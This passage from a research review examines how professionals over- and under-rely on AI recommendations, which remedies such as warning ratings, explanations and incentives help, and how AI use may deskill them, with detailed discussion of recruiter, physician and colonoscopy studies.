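| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% |

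Recruiters with the stronger AI were one percentage point less accurate than those with the weaker AI. If the two systems had the same effect on accuracy, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua's second measure gave more credit for right answers that recruiters were confident about. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI had a larger lead, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

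The effect on attention is clearer. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the stronger AI spent no extra time. This suggests that people check a system less when they believe it is better.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed all of its recommendations. They followed about 74% of them and were more than ten percentage points less accurate than the AI, so roughly seven in ten of their overrides must have been wrong. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those overrides were mistakes. The recruiters may have been inattentive, but their bigger problem was underreliance.

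Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would hold up if the experiment were repeated. The instructions for the two imperfect systems differed in tone as well as in the percentage. They said that one system had been performing "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had been performing "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording alone might have changed how hard recruiters worked.

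### Experiments with the general public

Studies of the general public tend to find higher rates of overreliance. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could choose whether to consult an AI. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. The people who asked for help were probably the least sure of the answer, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone, and especially not to professionals working in their own field.

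The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Extra effort probably also deters professionals, such as the caseworkers in the benefits office, who take much longer to disagree with a suggestion than to accept it.

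### Professionals who ignore good advice

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than the person alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, as we would expect if people often override a system that performs better than they do.

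*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, tested whether a language model helps physicians diagnose. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though the model did well by itself, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A later trial of GPT-4 in patient care found a modest improvement. Researchers have since tried giving suggestions aloud during a simulated consultation, while the physician is still gathering information. That study found signs of overreliance, so physicians' use of the advice doesn't show that they can judge it.

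Reliance also varies by specialty. The pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses contrasts its results with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images. The dermatologists relied more on the AI's advice when it was right than when it was wrong, but they relied little on it overall and mostly trusted their own judgment.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. The researchers analysed about as many trials as there were easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

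More experienced professionals generally rely less on AI, but this isn't always an advantage. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts with more years in pathology gave the AI's estimate less weight. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters also tended to rely on their own judgment, so they benefited less from the near-perfect AI. Their accuracy was 11 points higher than that of similar recruiters working alone, while the gain for less experienced recruiters was 17 points.

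Experience is more clearly useful when it helps people tell good advice from bad. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were less likely than medical students to follow the AI when it was wrong, and less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis of their own when the AI was right. The recruiters had no comparable advantage, perhaps because a job application contains few clues to someone's maths score.

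As AI systems improve, professionals have more to lose by ignoring them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment fell about ten points short of the stronger AI and about 15 points short of the near-perfect one. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined used systems from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems are far more capable. Unless people have become better at recognising good advice, the losses from underreliance have probably grown.

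### Do unrealistic error rates distort the results?

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the vignettes, and the mammogram researchers planted them in 30% of the images after the first ten. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong this often, so these experiments may exaggerate the danger of one that is wrong, say, 2% of the time.

The objection is right about the total number of bad decisions. It may be wrong about the chance that any particular error gets through. Suppose the staff in an experiment accept 40% of the wrong recommendations, and that staff at work are much less alert because they hardly ever see an error:

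| | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share accepted | Bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Workplace, equally alert staff | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Workplace, less alert staff | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The experiment produces more than ten times as many bad decisions as the workplace, even when workplace staff miss 90% of the errors. But workplace staff are less alert, so they are much more likely to miss the error in a claimant's file if it contains one of the 20 errors. The experiment therefore understates the risk to that claimant.

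Some evidence suggests that people become less alert when a system is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua's results on time also suggest this, although even his stronger AI was wrong in 15% of cases.

Dell’Acqua also gives a mathematical model of why this might happen. A recruiter can follow the AI at no cost, or can check the application carefully, at a cost C, and be certain of the right answer. C is a fraction of the value of a right decision. After seeing the AI's output, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability p, and checks only if

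C ≤ p ≤ 1 − C

If the effort of checking is a tenth of the value of a right decision, the recruiter checks when p is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the AI's answer is so likely to be right that checking isn't worth the effort. With a more accurate AI, more candidates fall outside the range, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

In this model, recruiters make mistakes only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect. With a useless AI, they check every candidate themselves, and a perfect AI is always right. Improving the AI can therefore make the final decisions less accurate at first. This result depends partly on the assumption that a careful check always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so even their careful checks would often have failed.

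The recruiter in the model is behaving rationally, given how mistakes affect the recruiter, but someone else may suffer most of the harm. If a caseworker saves ten minutes by skipping a check and wrongly refuses a family's claim, the family may lose its home.

Other features of these experiments could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice several obvious errors may become suspicious and start checking everything, which would make overreliance look rarer than it is. The mammogram researchers began with ten correct suggestions partly to avoid this. A physician reading a vignette can't examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, which could make overreliance look more common. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working model.

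The best test would use realistic error rates, but it would take a lot of work. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, each participant would have to review 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors. That would take a caseworker who clears sixty files a day more than three working weeks, whereas the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study finished in 75 minutes.

### Which remedies work?

High error rates in experiments can also make remedies look better than they are. Suppose a training course leads people to reject an extra 20% of wrong recommendations and an extra 5% of right ones, where each decision has two possible answers. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the course corrects 100 errors and creates 25. If only 2% are wrong, it corrects 4 and creates 49. A course that looked successful in an experiment with the first error rate would therefore do harm in a workplace with the second.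 A useful remedy has to help people tell wrong recommendations from right ones, rather than just make them more suspicious of all recommendations.

#### Warning about particular answers

The strongest result for professionals comes from a second trial by the team in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three of the vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

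The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. For comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the first trial, though that trial used an older model and different participants.

Qazi and colleagues call the intervention a nudge, but it also gave the physicians new information, because a red light warned them that a particular answer might be wrong. The trial tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so it can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have helped, because a single accuracy figure can't show which three recommendations contain the errors.

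The light may work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in the study, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the wrong answer would then get a green light. A physician who had learned to trust the light might check even less than before.

#### Explanations

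*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system's explanations help people catch its mistakes, as organisations often hope. The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries in a health competition. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

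The written reasons made no difference on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, screeners who saw reasons followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. Subjective criteria have no agreed right answer, so the extra 12 points can't all count as overreliance.

A later version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and also looks at their quality. Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but the AI's reasons brought no further improvement. They also found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. The screeners seem to have treated a coherent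 story as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

Earlier experiments had given mixed or discouraging results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 62.5% when they could see which features the AI had used. They followed 70.9% when they saw the outcome the AI predicted for each option. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a design that presents evidence for and against the options, so that people must weigh it themselves. The design did not improve participants' decisions, and they took longer than with a plain recommendation.

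An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check, as the route drawn through Fok and Weld's maze does. In the benefits office, "income too high" gives a caseworker little to check. A link to the source payslip would let the caseworker see in a few seconds that the system had counted a one-off payment as monthly income.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who have to give their own answer first can't simply adopt the AI's. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' study answered first, and even members of the public followed wrong advice in fewer than a fifth of the trials where they received it. The nurses in the pilot study accepted half of the wrong advice they received. But the tasks and participants were so different that the order of the steps may have had little to do with the gap. Neither study randomly assigned some people to answer first and others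 to see the advice from the start.

Deciding first doesn't remove the influence of the advice. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had already judged every image, yet they changed 38 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice. However, their first judgments were two weeks old, so they may have been less attached to them than someone who has just written down an answer. Deciding first also takes time, because staff have to work through each case before the AI can save them any effort.

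#### Incentives and feedback

In one of their experiments with the general public, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them how they were doing. Participants performed better, but wrong AI answers still made them less accurate. Because they received both together, the experiment doesn't show how much the payments and the feedback each contributed.

Dell'Acqua offered all his recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy and gave them feedback on their first 12 applications. The recruiters with the stronger AI still spent no more time on each application than people working alone. Because everyone received the bonus and feedback, we don't know whether the recruiters with the stronger AI would have spent less time without them.

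As an AI system becomes more reliable and its errors rarer, an organisation may have to pay more to motivate people to check it. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose a caseworker would want £2 for the effort of a careful check, and earns a bonus only when the check finds an error. The bonus has to be at least £20 if one recommendation in ten is wrong, and at least £2,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong.

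#### Training

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. General training in AI is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance. The training may have reduced overreliance, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The West Point results don't isolate the effect of training either, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

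More specific practice might do better. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To find out whether such exercises work, researchers would need to assign students to them at random and test everyone later on unfamiliar cases, some with correct AI advice and some with incorrect advice.

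## What deskilling is and what it is not

Switching off an AI system ends overreliance, because there is no longer any output to accept, but it doesn't restore a lost skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that people stop showing automation bias once the automation is gone, even though their own ability may have weakened while they used it.

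AI has deskilled a professional if three conditions hold:

- The person once had the ability.
- Their unaided performance has fallen.
- Their use of AI caused the fall.

Each condition rules out something that people often mistake for deskilling.

### Never learning the skill

Grover, a physician, describes a trainee who performs nearly all their early colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) with an AI system that marks suspicious spots. If the trainee misses growths when the system is down, this is never-skilling rather than deskilling, because they never acquired the skill. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call the loss of opportunities to learn "upskilling inhibition". Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that there is still no direct causal evidence of never-skilling among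 clinical trainees.

Experienced professionals can fail to learn things too. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) argues that a senior doctor is like a novice when faced with an unfamiliar disease. If AI supplies the diagnosis before the doctor has tried to work it out, the doctor may never learn to recognise that disease. Greengrass also describes mis-skilling, which is learning an AI system's mistakes. A caseworker who sees the system count student loans as wages every day may come to believe that this is the rule.

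A single test can't distinguish someone who has forgotten a skill from someone who never learned it, because both may fail. If no earlier result is available, the speed of learning can help tell them apart. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so Greengrass predicts that deskilled doctors will recover faster than never-skilled doctors will learn. The two groups also need different help. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), the remedy for deskilling is in principle to bring back the practice that AI displaced. For trainees, *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access to AI until they have basic clinical competence.

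### Feeling dependent on AI

Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but the survey measured their concern, not whether their skills had declined. For example, a caseworker may feel lost when AI recommendations are no longer available and still get as many claims right as before.

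*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and inferred from their confidence and how often they used AI that their skills were eroding. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. Their habits changed a lot, but people who consult AI more often may be just as capable without it.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that studies comparing heavy and light AI users at one point in time link heavier use to weaker critical thinking but don't establish that anyone's skills declined. People who already find critical thinking hard may use AI more.

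### Declines with other causes

Unaided performance can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a radiologist's eyesight may worsen with age. Comparing the radiologist with colleagues of the same age who don't use AI would help rule this out.

A change in caseload can look like deskilling even if nobody's ability has changed. Suppose a caseworker gets 95% of simple claims right and 70% of complex ones. When 80% of their claims are simple, they get 90% right overall. The office then lets the AI system settle most simple claims, so only half of the caseworker's claims are simple. Their overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although they still get 95% of simple claims and 70% of complex ones right.

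Lower effort is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A caseworker who is used to AI recommendations may resent doing a claim by hand during an outage, and rush it. Their results will look the same as those of a caseworker who has forgotten the rules.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly unaided results can fall. In three experiments, people solved fraction or reading problems with or without an AI assistant. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI solved 76% of these problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. In the larger and better controlled of the two fraction experiments, they solved 71%, compared with 77%, and the difference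 in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the reading problems each group answered, the AI group got about 83% right and the comparison group 90%. But people who answered may also have been trying less hard, especially as they earned nothing extra for right answers. The comparison group had also just spent the whole session practising unaided, so some of them may have improved. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to read, so these experiments are better evidence of lost effort and missed practice than of deskilling. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

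Effort can come back as soon as people have a reason to try, whereas lost ability usually takes practice to rebuild. Fast recovery therefore suggests lost effort but doesn't prove it, because lost ability can sometimes return quickly too. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students' median time had risen from 28.5 minutes to 34.1, and their median number of errors from 42 to 56. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its earlier level, but the quality of their work did not fully recover.

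A better test is to reward accuracy on the first unaided cases. If the reward alone restores a caseworker's old results, the problem was a lack of effort. If they improve only after working through some cases, they were probably out of practice.

Some experts may still have the skill and still be trying. Grover describes a suggestion, made about the best-known colonoscopy study, that doctors change where they look because they expect the AI to mark suspicious areas. If a reminder to search the whole picture fixes this at once, the doctor still has the skill. The reason makes no difference to a patient whose growth is missed, but a hospital needs to know it to choose between reminders, better incentives and retraining.

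People who put in less effort may also lose skill over time. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance reduces effort, which degrades skill. This result partly follows from the model's assumption that AI assistance and human effort are perfect substitutes. The model also predicts no fall in productivity if skills decay slowly enough, so the danger to productivity depends on how fast real skills decay.

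### How skills fade

The process begins with cognitive offloading, such as letting the system recall a rule or compare possibilities. Greengrass warns that people may also stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning is good enough.

How much of a task people hand to AI seems to affect how well they later work without it. In Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment, participants who used AI mainly to get answers later solved 65% of problems unaided, compared with 76% for those who used it for hints or clarification. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

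Offloading reduces practice even when the job looks unchanged. The caseworker still opens sixty files a day, but now reads a two-line reason instead of the payslips and the tenancy agreement. Macnamara and colleagues point out that a skill can fall into disuse when a machine takes over only part of a task, as well as when a person stops doing the task altogether.

Unused skills decay at different rates. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone returning to a task may therefore work at close to their old pace but make more mistakes. Rates also vary between tasks. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills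 in defibrillation and emergency airway management decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts for more than a year.

Thinking skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, according to *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which analyzed 189 results from 53 articles. This is worrying for users of AI, because AI mostly takes over thinking tasks.

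Diagnostic skills may become less precise before they are lost. Greengrass predicts that a doctor who is out of practice will increasingly confuse similar diseases and favour the more familiar one. In the benefits office, a caseworker might remember how to treat wages but no longer notice when a payment is a one-off. Perceptual skills are harder to classify, because reading a scan involves both seeing and judging. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that radiologists who use AI may get worse at detecting subtle abnormalities and at telling similar ones apart, but their paper is theoretical and contains no new data.

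The published rates of skill decay probably overstate how fast professionals who use AI will lose their skills. They mostly describe people who stopped practising completely, many of whom were beginners. A caseworker who has done the job for 20 years and still works out a few claims by hand each week should keep much more of their skill.

Professionals may not notice their own decline. A surgeon who hasn't operated for a year knows they are rusty, but Macnamara and colleagues argue that one who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant gets no such warning, because the good results hide what the surgeon can no longer do alone. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. This is only indirect evidence about awareness of lost skill,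 because the participants were misjudging their assisted work. Even professionals who notice a decline may not admit it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) reports that practitioners often downplay how far their skills have decayed.

### How to measure deskilling

An ideal study would test people without AI before they start using it, at intervals while they use it, and again after they stop. It would also test a comparison group that never used AI. Here are some invented results for caseworkers, showing the share of test claims they got right unaided:

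| | Before | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 2 more months, with nobody using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for 12 months | 86% | 82% | 78% | 84% |
| Never used AI | 85% | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Over the year, the AI users' accuracy fell by 8 percentage points and the other group's by 1, so AI use probably accounts for about 7 points of the AI users' decline. If a bonus for accuracy made no difference to the 12-month result, low effort would be unlikely to explain the decline. Ordinary practice appears to have restored most of the lost skill (last column).

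Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a formal measure, which they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average result of people who have just lost the AI − average result of people who never had it

They interpret a negative number as a sign of deskilling, but under the three conditions above, it isn't enough. If two groups of new caseworkers both start at 80%, and a year later the AI users are still at 80% while the others have reached 86%, the skilling effect is −6 points. Nobody has lost a skill, but the AI users have missed the chance to improve. The test before AI use begins makes it possible to distinguish this from a loss of skill.

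Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start using it or lose it at different times. The staggered withdrawals would show whether the effect grows with exposure. They would also reduce the problem that every unaided test gives people some practice. For the same reason, *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends separating what people have retained from what they relearn during the test.

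Such a trial would need many participants, because 12 monthly stages would create 24 different schedules, each needing at least one participant and preferably many more. Most researchers don't attempt anything similar. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the system.

### When does losing a skill do harm?

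Few drivers today could start a car with a hand crank, and it hardly matters. The argument that deskilling is harmful therefore needs more than a decline. It has three premises:

1. Using AI will make the skill decline.
2. People will still need the skill.
3. Nothing else will supply it when they do.

In surgery, one feared loss of skill turned out to matter less than expected. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't deal with complications because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen to 20 years later, Chehade says, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is a case of never-skilling, and the technology wasn't AI, but the second premise works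 in the same way. One surgeon's recollection can't establish that the change was safe. His claim also covers only many of the complications, and patients who needed open surgery in the meantime still depended on somebody knowing how to do it. A hospital could meet that need by keeping a few such surgeons on call, and then the third premise would fail too.

The argument is much stronger for a pilot in an emergency. Aviation research gives some support to the first premise, at least for the thinking part of flying. The second holds because, as Macnamara and colleagues explain, an autopilot typically disengages when conditions go outside its normal range, so the pilots need their skills when the machine can't help. The third holds because nobody else can board the plane, and a co-pilot who has spent years flying with the same automation may be just as out of practice. It therefore makes sense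 for every airline pilot to keep practising, even if most never face such an emergency.

A caseworker judging an appeal falls in between. The caseworker has to work through the claimant's payslips and tenancy agreement to find out whether the refusal was wrong. It is unknown whether caseworkers would have lost this ability, so the first premise is plausible but unproven. The second holds as long as claimants have the right to a fresh human judgment. Asking the same AI system again is no substitute, since it may repeat its mistake.

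The third premise depends on how the office organises the work. Unlike an emergency in the air, an appeal can wait a few days for a specialist. If 100 caseworkers each decide 60 claims a day, and claimants appeal against 1% of the decisions, there will be 60 appeals a day. If each appeal takes an hour, eight full-time specialists could handle them, so the office would need eight people who can judge a claim unaided, rather than 100. But it has to replace those eight when they retire, and if every other caseworker has only ever worked with the AI, nobody will be ready to take over.

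### Is AI like a calculator?

Optimists reply that earlier tools also took over old skills and freed people to develop better ones. Natali and colleagues contrast the "use it or lose it" view of medical skill with the view that AI will extend doctors' abilities, as the stethoscope and medical imaging did. Calculators are the best-studied example. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found that using calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), schools adapted by protecting core skills and putting more emphasis on higher-order reasoning.

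This is good evidence that handing part of a task to a machine needn't make people worse at the rest. But the pupils had teachers whose job was to make sure they learned, and an office that buys an AI system to clear files faster has no one in that role. The studies also took place in classrooms, so they provide little evidence about whether adults who already knew arithmetic kept the skill.

The usual counterargument is that generative AI takes over judgment itself. Someone using a calculator still does the reasoning, but a generative system can read the file, choose the rule, reach a conclusion and write the reason for it. Margondai and colleagues describe this as offloading the composition of thought, whereas earlier tools took over only storage and calculation. If so, the machine can also do the higher-order reasoning that pupils with calculators moved on to.

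That is a good reason not to treat the calculator studies as reassurance, but it doesn't show that judgment will decline. Margondai and colleagues call such a decline a hypothesis with early and limited support. A decline also might not be harmful. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to maintain a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in almost all circumstances. But they expect medicine to keep needing human experts, because new viruses and unusual injuries will keep producing cases that AI hasn't learned from. Such cases will probably become rarer as AI improves, but it is hard to know in advance which ones they will be.

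A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a machine can easily do but pupils must understand before they can learn algebra. Working out routine claims may play a similar role for caseworkers by teaching them what a normal file looks like. If they spend less time on routine claims, they could instead become better at interviewing claimants, provided the office gives them time for interviews rather than more files.

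## Whether professionals have lost skill through using AI

Few researchers have tested professionals' unaided skill before and after they started using AI. The best-known tests come from colonoscopy, where a Polish study found a decline but studies in Norway and Japan did not. Experiments with programmers, students and the general public show that people often learn less when AI does the work for them, but learning less is different from losing a skill.

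Surveys make deskilling look more certain than tests do. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. A manager may assume that staff who ask AI about everything can no longer work alone, without having seen how they work when they don't use it.

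### The adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for adenomas during a colonoscopy and usually remove the ones they find. In ordinary practice nobody can count the ones they miss, so hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

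A doctor who examines 200 patients and finds adenomas in 50 of them has an adenoma detection rate of 25%. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more bowel cancer.

The adenoma detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the same doctor would score 25% if half the patients were 60 or over, but 21% if three in ten were. The rate also counts patients rather than adenomas, so a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all four.

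### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for marking suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the system on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

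The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the clinics had AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other results changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is only mildly reassuring, because the doctors found roughly 90 of them across both periods, too few to reveal a modest decline.

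The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI during the same months. Anything else that changed at the clinics that winter could have caused the decline. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

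Differences in the patients' recorded characteristics don't explain the fall in the detection rate. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate slightly, but the share of men rose, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. For age alone to explain the whole fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. The new patients may still have had fewer adenomas because they differed in some way that the clinics didn't record well. The reason for the examination, for example, was unknown for more than a third of them.

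Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could also have left the doctors more rushed or more tired. The best evidence on whether they rushed would be the withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report it.

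The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. For the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would deskill women more than men. Rates also fell furthest at the two clinics where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results are partly luck and the next results tend to be closer to average. That can explain why the highest scorers fell most, but it can't explain why the average for all 19 fell unless the group as a whole was lucky in the first period.

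On days with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the 28.4% they achieved before they started using AI, although this difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, AI should have made up for much of this on days when they used it. The low rates on both kinds of day suggest that different patients or busier doctors caused part of the fall.

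Even if AI caused some of the decline, it may not have been deskilling, because the doctors kept practising without AI. They performed 648 colonoscopies without it in the second period, over 80% of the 795 they performed in the first. The 648 leaves out any among the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic, which the researchers excluded. Skills don't normally fade from disuse when people use them almost as often as before. Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths for them.

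*Augmentation or erosion* therefore classifies the Polish result as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it. That seems right. The study is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but newspapers and researchers often cite it as if it were already a controlled trial.

### No clear fall in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, rather than how often they found an adenoma. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and the doctor judges its size during the examination,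 so this measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth is.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, found more polyps with AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

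The inexperienced doctors probably kept none of their improvement, even though their final average of 36.3% was higher than at the start. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they counted for much less in the final average. If every inexperienced doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's average would still have risen to about 35.8%.

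A steady rate also doesn't prove that AI did the inexperienced doctors no harm. On average, they did their last-phase colonoscopies about 17 months after those in the first phase, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve. They might have improved more without AI, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no group of inexperienced doctors who never used AI.

The experienced doctors' results are easier to interpret because their skills were more settled. But AI didn't help them find more polyps even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to an AI system are unlikely to lose skill by using it, so we may not learn much from the trial about doctors who depend on one.

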